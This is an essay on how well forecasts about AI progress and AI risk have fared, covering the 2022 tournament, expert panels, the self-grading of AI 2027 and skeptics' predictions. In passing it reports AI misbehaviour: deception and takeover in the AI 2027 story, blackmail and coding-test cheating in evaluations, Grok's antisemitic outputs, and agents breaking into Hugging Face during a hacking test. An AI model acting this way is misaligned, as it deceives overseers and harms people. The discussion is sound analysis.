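Each side would probably have pictured a different event when answering. A skeptic asked about an AI that resists shutdown may imagine a trivial case that just meets the definition, while a concerned person may imagine an AI defying a government. When something in between happens, both can honestly say it wasn't what they had in mind, but someone who just wants to keep their original forecast can say the same thing.

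Writing down reasons in advance makes it harder to explain away a finding later. One skeptic, James, explained beforehand why a finding of dangerous abilities might not matter much. The abilities could be very weak, for instance, and people would respond by improving their safeguards. If the abilities turn out to be strong, James can no longer use the first reason. Some concerned forecasters wrote that the same finding would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators were catching problems in time, while others expected to become more worried. Any of these reactions would sound reasonable after the event, so the written record is the only way to tell which one a person had expected to have.

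Most of the questions resolve by 2030, and the answers will show which group forecast the intervening years better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect our trust in either group's estimate for 2100.

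## Scoring the concerned and the skeptics on near-term AI questions

Most of the cruxes that concerned and skeptical forecasters wrote down in 2023 won't resolve until 2030. But the skeptics in that project came from a larger tournament held a year earlier, and enough of its questions have resolved for the Forecasting Research Institute to compare scores.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Finally, the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of argument.

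The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the answers were known. Answers to the longest-range questions, which extend to 2100, would come too late for such prizes, so participants also predicted how the other participants would answer them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for people who predicted those responses well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

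The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that by 2100 AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, about an eighth as much. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6 percent and 1 percent. (Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives the 6 and 1 percent figures for AI alone in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), but he seems to have been speaking from memory.) The groups were closer on catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave that a 20 percent chance by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 9 percent.

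Experts and superforecasters are only rough stand-ins for the concerned and the skeptics. The median AI expert gave 3 percent, far below the 25 percent at which the concerned group in the 2023 project started. Still, about 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange ideas seriously.

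### What had happened by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the 38 were about AI's performance on particular tests. Three of these tests were MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages. The fourth question was about AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, on which Christiano and Yudkowsky had also bet. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

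| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than they got, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions.

To turn forecasts like these into a grade, forecasters often use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

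(p − o)²,

where p is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts' 8.6 percent scores 0.835. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent would have scored 0.25. If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.0074. The superforecasters would then have come out ahead by less than 0.01, whereas in fact they came out behind by 0.12.

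The Brier score also gives people a reason to report what they really think. If q is the true chance of the event, a forecaster who says p can expect to score

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Anyone who exaggerates in either direction can therefore expect a worse score than they would get by answering honestly.

Treating each outcome in the table as a yes-or-no event gives the superforecasters an average score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both scores are much worse than they would get by saying 50 percent every time. But the table lists only events that happened, and someone who correctly gives 10 percent to each of a hundred events will score very badly on the ten or so that occur. To judge the two groups fairly, we also need their forecasts for events that didn't happen.

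### A tie overall

Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

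The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on AI but further off on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024; the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both areas, experts expected more from new technology than superforecasters did. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about the technologies in their own field, and AI was the field where that optimism proved more accurate.

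Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend.

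### Four questions that are nearly one

The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three AI outcomes were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If we treat the four questions as unrelated, we can multiply these ratios, and the evidence favors the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended largely on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so anyone who underestimated that would probably have given all four too low a probability. If the four questions in effect test only that one judgment, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

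Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help much. If n questions have the same spread of scores and each pair has a correlation of c, they contain as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c)

unrelated questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the four AI questions are worth 1.6 unrelated ones. Thirty-eight such questions would be worth just under two, and a thousand would still be worth less than two.

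Suppose the right probability for each of 38 events is 30 percent. One forecaster says 30 percent every time, and another says 60. If the events are unrelated, the second forecaster gets the better Brier score only about 2 percent of the time. If the events all happen or fail together, that rises to 30 percent, the same as for a single question. A commentator who was right about the last three model releases may therefore have been right about only one thing, and a ranking based on a few years of AI benchmarks will often rank the worse forecaster first.

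### Accuracy and fear of extinction

The institute had hoped to learn whether better short-range forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This could mean that accuracy is unrelated to fear of AI, but the questions may also have been poor at separating the worried from the unworried. A commenter on the tournament's announcement quotes its finding that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Scoring can't distinguish between people who make the same forecasts about 2025, even if they disagree about 2100.

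A noisy measure of skill would also hide a real relationship. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as 0.15 on average. With 169 people, that is about the smallest correlation a standard test would detect. The result is therefore better evidence against a strong link in either direction than against a modest one. It doesn't support skeptics who say that good forecasters aren't afraid of AI, or concerned people who say that anyone who saw the progress coming is afraid of it.

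### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys forecasters every month in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project announced in *Introducing LEAP*. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison.

In late 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert "is substantially underestimating the progress" of the best systems.

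A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five correct answers. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two more than those models had collectively. The forecast was still too low, since the question was about the best single system, but a difference of a few problems is little evidence for judging several years of forecasts.

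The panel had another near-miss within weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members forecast a measure from METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities. It estimates the longest software task that AI can complete at least 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was about 20 to 25 minutes short of the median forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year.

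In the same survey, superforecasters no longer appeared to expect slower AI progress than experts did. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030. Both groups also forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, assuming that happens this century. Superforecasters said 2047 and experts said 2050. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

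Superforecasters had also changed their minds more than experts had. In mid-2025, both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Nine months later, the average among superforecasters who answered again had risen from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06. People who simply wanted to believe that AI would fizzle out could have kept their earlier ratings.

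In another survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the best human forecasters on the institute's test by 2028, which made superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary gives a very different picture from the full report. The company has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection may still be right.

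### What a shared error says about bias

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, even though the experts were more worried about AI. A motive that only one group has can't explain an error that both made. Wanting AI to be harmless, which an AI safety researcher might suggest as the superforecasters' motive, wouldn't explain why the experts made the same error. If people who fear AI exaggerate what it can do because they want to be proved right, as a skeptic might say, the experts should have overestimated its progress.

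Motivated reasoning could still explain part of the difference between the experts and the superforecasters. Based on the averages in the table, the experts' odds on the AI outcomes were about three times the superforecasters'. That kind of reasoning could produce a gap that large, but so could knowing more about language models in 2022, and the scores can't show which it was.

Both groups may also have shared a motive. Forecasters who care about their reputations may be more afraid of looking gullible than of looking dull, and many people had already looked gullible for predicting rapid progress in AI. Or they may just have been in the habit of expecting little change, which is a good rule for most of the world, as the simple algorithms showed, but fails when something is improving quickly.

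Forecasters have been slow to stop underestimating AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and the true result on MATH was higher than almost anything they had considered likely. By Carlsmith's reasoning, a forecaster who expects the next result to be higher than her forecast should raise her forecast now. Someone who knows this history and keeps guessing low needs a better explanation than bad luck, though the three projects did not all involve the same people.

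One result from the tournament applies specifically to the concerned. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for confirming evidence more freely when a bad score is unlikely to embarrass them.

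The first finding can be explained without motivated reasoning, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people should give low probabilities for 2030 and high ones for 2100. The overestimate of others' worry is harder to explain that way, but people often assume that others agree with them, whatever the subject. As the card puzzle showed, people can also search for confirmation without wanting a particular answer. And skeptics escape embarrassment over their long-range forecasts just as easily, because someone who said 0.38 percent in 2022 won't be around in 2100 to answer for it.

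### From 2025 to 2100

People who want to use short-range scores to judge long-range claims can point out that forecasting skill is real. In a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015, some people and methods did substantially better than the baselines. A good record on other questions seems a better reason to trust someone's opinion about 2100 than a doctorate or a confident manner. Superforecasters' defenders add that an AI could cause extinction only by winning some kind of struggle with humanity, so judging the risk takes knowledge of war and politics as well as software.

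Near-term results also matter because the risk depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. A skeptic whose low estimate relies on AI staying weak should reconsider it after four benchmarks showed stronger AI than that view implies. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2100 a 0.225 percent chance, and 1 percent if AGI arrived by 2070. The median expert went from 2 percent to 6. If both groups agreed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the ratio between their estimates would shrink from about 9 to 6, leaving most of the disagreement in place. The remaining disagreement is about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, and a score on MATH is little evidence about either.

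Superforecasters earned their name on questions that were settled within about two years. Nobody has shown that the same people are best on questions that span decades, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this as an open problem. A commenter on the institute's announcement named three forecasters or groups with strong recent records, including the forecasting team Samotsvety, who all put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample, which he may have noticed because he agreed with the forecasters.

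Another difficulty is that researchers "don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", as Karger says in his interview. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in…") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The two versions also included different examples, and experienced forecasters are probably less easily swayed. But experts and superforecasters differ on AI by only a factor of eight, so even a much smaller wording effect could matter.

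Scores can't easily settle the disagreement between the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, because there is only one AI transition to observe. If there were a series of unrelated threats, and one of these probabilities was right for all of them, it would take about 80 threats to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the experts if they were right, and about 160 to reach the same odds in favor of the superforecasters if they were.

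*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that such forecasts are highly misleading. If its two writers announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence before considering the number. By the same reasoning, a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent shouldn't reassure anyone just because the forecaster was good at predicting elections. Karger replies that policymakers already rely on some estimate of the risk, usually unstated, and that a published figure at least gives them something to disagree with.

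In place of a long-range score, the tournament scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers, but this measure has the same problem. People who did well on it gave lower estimates of extinction from every cause. This does little to support the skeptics, because superforecasters outscored experts mainly by being better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasting together for years, so their scores may reflect knowledge of one another's opinions more than an ability to predict the future.

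The next large batch of questions is due in 2030 and will provide a more direct test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent. The institute plans to check whether the people who were most accurate about 2024 are also the most accurate about 2030, and later about 2050. A strong correlation in 2030 would be the first real evidence that skill at AI forecasting lasts beyond a couple of years, though it would cover only eight of the 78 years between the tournament and 2100.

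## AI 2027 and predictions graded by their own authors

Most people who make predictions about AI have no research institute to score them, so if anyone checks the predictions later, it is usually the forecaster. The most detailed example comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of researchers concerned about AI risk. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story with specific dates for how AI might develop through the end of 2027. They have graded it twice since.

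### A forecast written as a story

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI agents to speed up its own research. The agents take over much of the coding in early 2026, and the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026. During 2027, OpenBrain's AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. In one of the two endings, an AI with its own goals wipes out humanity, and in the other, people slow down in time to keep control.

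*AI 2027* includes numbers that anyone can check later, such as the revenue and market value of the leading company, OpenBrain. In the story, OpenBrain trains its best public model of late 2025 with 10²⁷ calculations, 50 times as many as it took to train GPT-4.

AI 2027 is a story without probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team wanted the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but a vague story would have been hard to check. AI progress in the story moves at close to the speed of Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland expected slower progress. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a skeptic's post from 2025, he puts the story at roughly his 80th percentile, meaning he gave AI about a one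 in five chance of moving at least that fast. If AI falls behind the story, that counts against Kokotajlo's original forecast much more than against Lifland's.

### How they reached 65 percent

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland compared 15 predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100 percent means AI is on AI 2027's schedule and 50 percent means it is moving half as fast.

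The team's figure for the growth of OpenAI's market value is easy to recompute. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out at the start of April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI took six months, reaching that value in October. Its pace was therefore 33 to 50 percent of the predicted one, which is consistent with the team's published figure of 44 percent.

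The result depends on the end date used. The grading covered 2025 through December 31, and $500 billion was still the latest valuation the team used. Measuring to the end of December gives only 22 to 33 percent. A few months later, Lifland judged that market values were about on schedule, because they were close to the story's $1 trillion figure for April 2026. A private company's official value changes only when investors buy shares, so a single funding round can move this measure from far behind to on schedule.

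| Measure | In the story | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's market value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October | 44% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 116% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | Up from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 19% on a straight line |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Two versions of the forecast | METR's measurements | 66% or 104% |
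| Speedup of AI software research | Faster than at the start of 2025 | About what the team had first assumed for the start of 2025 | 17% |

The revenue pace follows from Lifland's remark that revenue and market value averaged 80 percent. The SWE-bench Verified figure is the 2.5 points gained divided by the 13 expected.

The coding measure has two scores because the team had published a graph with an error in it. AI progressed at 66 percent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace the team's forecasting model gave for a scenario this fast. Readers saw the graph, so 66 percent is the fairer grade for what the team told the public, while 104 percent is more useful for judging the model.

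The team calculated an overall score by combining scores within each subject and then across subjects, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. They did this because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want that subject to dominate. Combining all 15 directly would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The team's choice doesn't look self-serving, since it made *AI 2027* look less accurate.

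In AI 2027, the leap to superintelligence begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends after 33 months. At 65 percent of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and end after 51 months, in mid-2029. At 84 percent, it would begin in May 2027 and end in mid-2028. The team also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which pushed their adjusted dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

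### The second grading

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the measures and how they are averaged. Kokotajlo used 75 percent to work out dates.

The team had also changed which predictions they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. Old predictions do become less useful for measuring current speed, and the two changes probably moved the average in opposite directions. But judging how good the original forecasts were requires including the old misses along with the new results.

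The biggest error found in the second grading was in the prediction about how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey the team had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year before, and wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A commenter trusted the survey more, objecting that the team mostly notice people who care about AI. A team member agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey. He also suggested that they might have left the subject out, since AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. That is a good argument, and the commenter accepted it, but he made it only after the prediction had failed. The team would have been in a stronger position if they had said in 2025 which predictions were about the speed of AI progress.

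A similar problem may arise when Kokotajlo and Lifland grade 2026. Their first grading gave two forecasts for the coding measure at the end of that year. The original model implied tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, while a newer model set to the story's speed implied about a working year, or some 2,000 hours. The forecasts differ by a factor of about 17, and one reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked which was the prediction. METR's figure was just over three hours in May 2026. Even the lower forecast would require more than five doublings in under eight months, although Kokotajlo and Lifland think the figure doubles about every four months.

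### Grading sentences

Grading predictions without numbers required more judgment. AI 2027 described advertisements for agents that could order a burrito. The team counted this as correct because OpenAI launched its agent with an animation of it booking a trip. They had also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They didn't think many people used agents that way, but judged the prediction right in spirit. They admitted one clear miss. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it in the story, but the real gap appeared to be two months at most. They also admitted that a passage about training models to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

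Readers found places where the grading was generous. The team had written that companies would update their models "frequently", which one reader took to mean every day or week. The same reader noticed that companies were releasing their best models much sooner after building them than the story had suggested. A team member agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. Another reader questioned the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. The team's evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their safety classifications, but Anthropic did so because it couldn't rule out the danger, which is weaker evidence than having measured it.

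The August update shows how leniently a prediction can be graded. The story put the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's. One copy of the update gives the actual gap as four months and another, on the AI Futures Project's site, gives it as seven, yet both call the prediction "basically right". Either number is close enough to six to defend that grade, but no one had said beforehand how large an error would still count as right.

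The same applies to people who don't fear AI. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades an annual set of forecasts about the industry, and of ten made in 2025 it counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20 percent if partial hits count as misses and 70 percent if they count as hits. The report keeps the original wording, gives a reason for every verdict, and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Self-graders can also be too hard on themselves. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its writer's prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The writer had decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but found on a closer look that the case was ambiguous.

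### Outside graders

Other people have graded parts of *AI 2027*. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the story's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, weeks late. The writer had used a newer version of the benchmark named in the story, and corrected the post when a reader pointed this out.

The blog Second Thoughts was less impressed. It argued that the most important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, which had a pace of only 17 percent, because the story's leap to superintelligence depends on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that this score was harsh. Before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, they had overestimated how large the speedup already was at the start of 2025. They were like a driver who thinks he is at mile 50 and expects to reach mile 80 in an hour, but is really at mile 25. An hour later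 he is at mile 55. He has covered the 30 miles he expected, but measured from mile 50 he has covered only five, or 17 percent. Their reply is fair about the rate of improvement, but the speedup is still behind the forecast, and nobody measures it well.

Praise has come from less independent judges, such as Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging. His Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo got it all right in his 2021 story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, then lists exceptions. For example, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive.

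A forecaster can avoid some of these difficulties by letting someone else write and settle the questions. The writer of the blog Planned Obsolescence did this for 2025, using a survey run by the forecasting group Sage. The writer's forecasts were too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The survey's forecasters as a group made the same two mistakes. They expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but the best was 81 percent, and they expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

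### Revising the dates in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They moved their forecasts later during 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in August 2026.

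Moving a forecast in both directions doesn't rule out a motive, although someone who only wanted to hear that AI was coming soon would have had trouble publishing the delays. Little showed that a person with a constant wish can respond to all the news just as an honest person would. Some of the reasons for the revisions were easier to check than others. New measurements from METR accounted for part of the change, but Kokotajlo also cut the length of task he thought AI must manage from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

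In the August update, he was struck that three methods of forecasting coding automation gave nearly the same date, and he became a little more confident. The team acknowledges that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing the inputs. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, though Lifland had already seen those of one simplified model. This precaution is sensible, but someone who already expects a date of 2028 may find inputs that lead to it reasonable without having to calculate the result.

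Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts still differ by about two years. A reader pointed out that the gap wasn't closing, and one of them replied that this was causing him "angst". They work together, study the same data and have staked their reputations on the same scenario. If they can differ by two years, two people with less in common can presumably differ by more without either being biased.

The team also clarified in August that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, so a delay caused by a government or company slowing it down won't count as a miss. That makes sense for a forecast about technology, but future graders will also have to judge what caused any delay.

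### From speed to danger

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which humanity goes extinct and one in which it survives, and they share the same events until late 2027. Even if AI had followed the scenario exactly up to now, that would fit both endings equally well.

Only a few predictions about misaligned behavior were specific enough to grade. The clearest was that by late 2025, AI in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die and Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically. A footnote excluded cases in which users had encouraged the AI. Grok, xAI's chatbot, later called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. The team lists this as a possible counterexample but doesn't decide whether it counts, because users had prompted only some of the behavior. Because the prediction was reassuring, admitting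 a miss would have lowered the team's score but strengthened the case that AI is hard to control.

In the story, the late-2025 model also flatters its users often and, in a few staged tests, hides evidence that it failed a task. People could grade these claims if they first agreed on a test and on what "often" means. The story leaves open whether training has made the model honest or only taught it to look honest, so nothing that happened in 2025 could have contradicted it on this point. One commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that people can grade capabilities strictly, but can't grade "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong.

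### The charge that doom can't be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader complaint about people worried about AI risk, though they are responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not to *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will end up with alien preferences, and that once it is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues answer that a theory about deep learning should also predict something about today's systems, which millions of people use every day and rarely, if ever, catch plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendliness tells us little about their underlying preferences. Barnett and colleagues respond that the same reasoning would let us suspect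 a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

The book's position on friendly behavior is coherent. If dangerous AI would hide its aims while it was weak, good behavior now would be nearly as likely from dangerous AI as from safe AI, and should barely change anyone's credence. But Yudkowsky and Soares also list six kinds of bad behavior as support for their theory, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks. By the rule Carlsmith applied to himself, if seeing such behavior should raise their credence, not seeing it should have lowered it. They can treat the bad behavior as strong evidence and the good behavior as none at all only if they expected the good behavior almost everywhere.

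Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They say all six kinds of behavior are human rather than alien, since people blackmail, cheat and hate. A theory of "human drives" that covers both kindness and Hitler's actions would fit almost anything a chatbot might do. Neither pair of theories came with an advance list of behavior it ruled out.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised other objections. One argued that some dangers can't appear until AI is very capable, so demanding evidence from weaker systems is unreasonable. When researchers do produce the behavior in a test, critics call the test artificial. Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too. This objection seems hard to answer, because Barnett and colleagues say that superintelligent AI would be acceptable if it were morally similar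 to people, and people's morals vary a great deal.

They do make one claim that events could test. They expect AI to spend a long time powerful enough to cause trouble but not to take over, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them. They give no date for this and don't say what would show they were wrong, which is the same fault they find in the book.

The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and open their essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They would have a lot to lose by agreeing. Kokotajlo and Lifland would be embarrassed if AI stalled. Both camps have changed their published views on the speed of AI after evidence went against them. Barnett and Besiroglu had bet on slower progress, and one of them later admitted that his timelines were too long. Further benchmark results may not bring the two camps closer to agreement. According to Epoch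 AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize is how much they think one can learn from benchmarks about progress toward human-level AI.

### Skeptics' predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, publishes predictions every year. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects and grades other people's forecasts, includes his claim that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks by the end of 2025. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up the tasks for a bet that runs to the end of 2027. The claim gives a number and a deadline, so it would have been proved wrong if any one system had solved five of the tasks before 2026.

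The claim was also fairly safe, because any given dramatic event is unlikely to happen in a particular year. The same collection marks several bold forecasts as false, including one that gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A skeptic deserves credit for being right about a short deadline only if the other side expected something different. Being right about a short deadline is also weak evidence about extinction, because an AI that fails six tasks out of ten this year may pass all ten in five years.

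No skeptic seems to have published and graded predictions as detailed as those in *AI 2027*. The nearest equivalent may be *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Its writer thought the *AI 2027* story was "way off" and realized that gloating at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count without a public record. Lifland replied that in his median case he agreed with most of the predictions, so those coming true would hardly count against him.

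The skeptic's list also has some vague wording. He predicts that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027, and that "nothing particularly scary happens" beyond the hype already around in 2025. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. According to a commenter on the August update, most members of the public who heard about the break-in dismissed it as hype. Someone will have to decide whether it was particularly scary, and if the skeptic does, he will be grading his own prediction.

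## Premortems on beliefs about AI risk

In a premortem, forecasters imagine that their forecast has already turned out wrong and ask why. Forecasters who grade themselves usually ask this only after events have proved them wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for project teams, and it needs some changes to work on a belief about AI.

### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a meeting held after a team has heard its plan but before it starts work. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too tactful to mention. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards the manager goes through the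 list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

The leader says that the project has already failed, so nobody has to seem disloyal by predicting failure. One team was building software for planning military air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one program would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster method but had been reluctant to bring it up.

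In that case, one person in the room already knew the problem and others knew the solution, so the team only needed to get them talking. Someone examining their own belief alone can't draw on what colleagues have left unsaid, so they need the method to help them find reasons they hadn't thought of or had been avoiding.

### The 30 percent claim

Klein supports the method with 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which he says found that people became 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for a future outcome when they imagined it had already happened. Collins describes the finding more modestly in *The premortem*. People who treated an event as certain to have happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who treated it as something that might happen. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could all be worthless.

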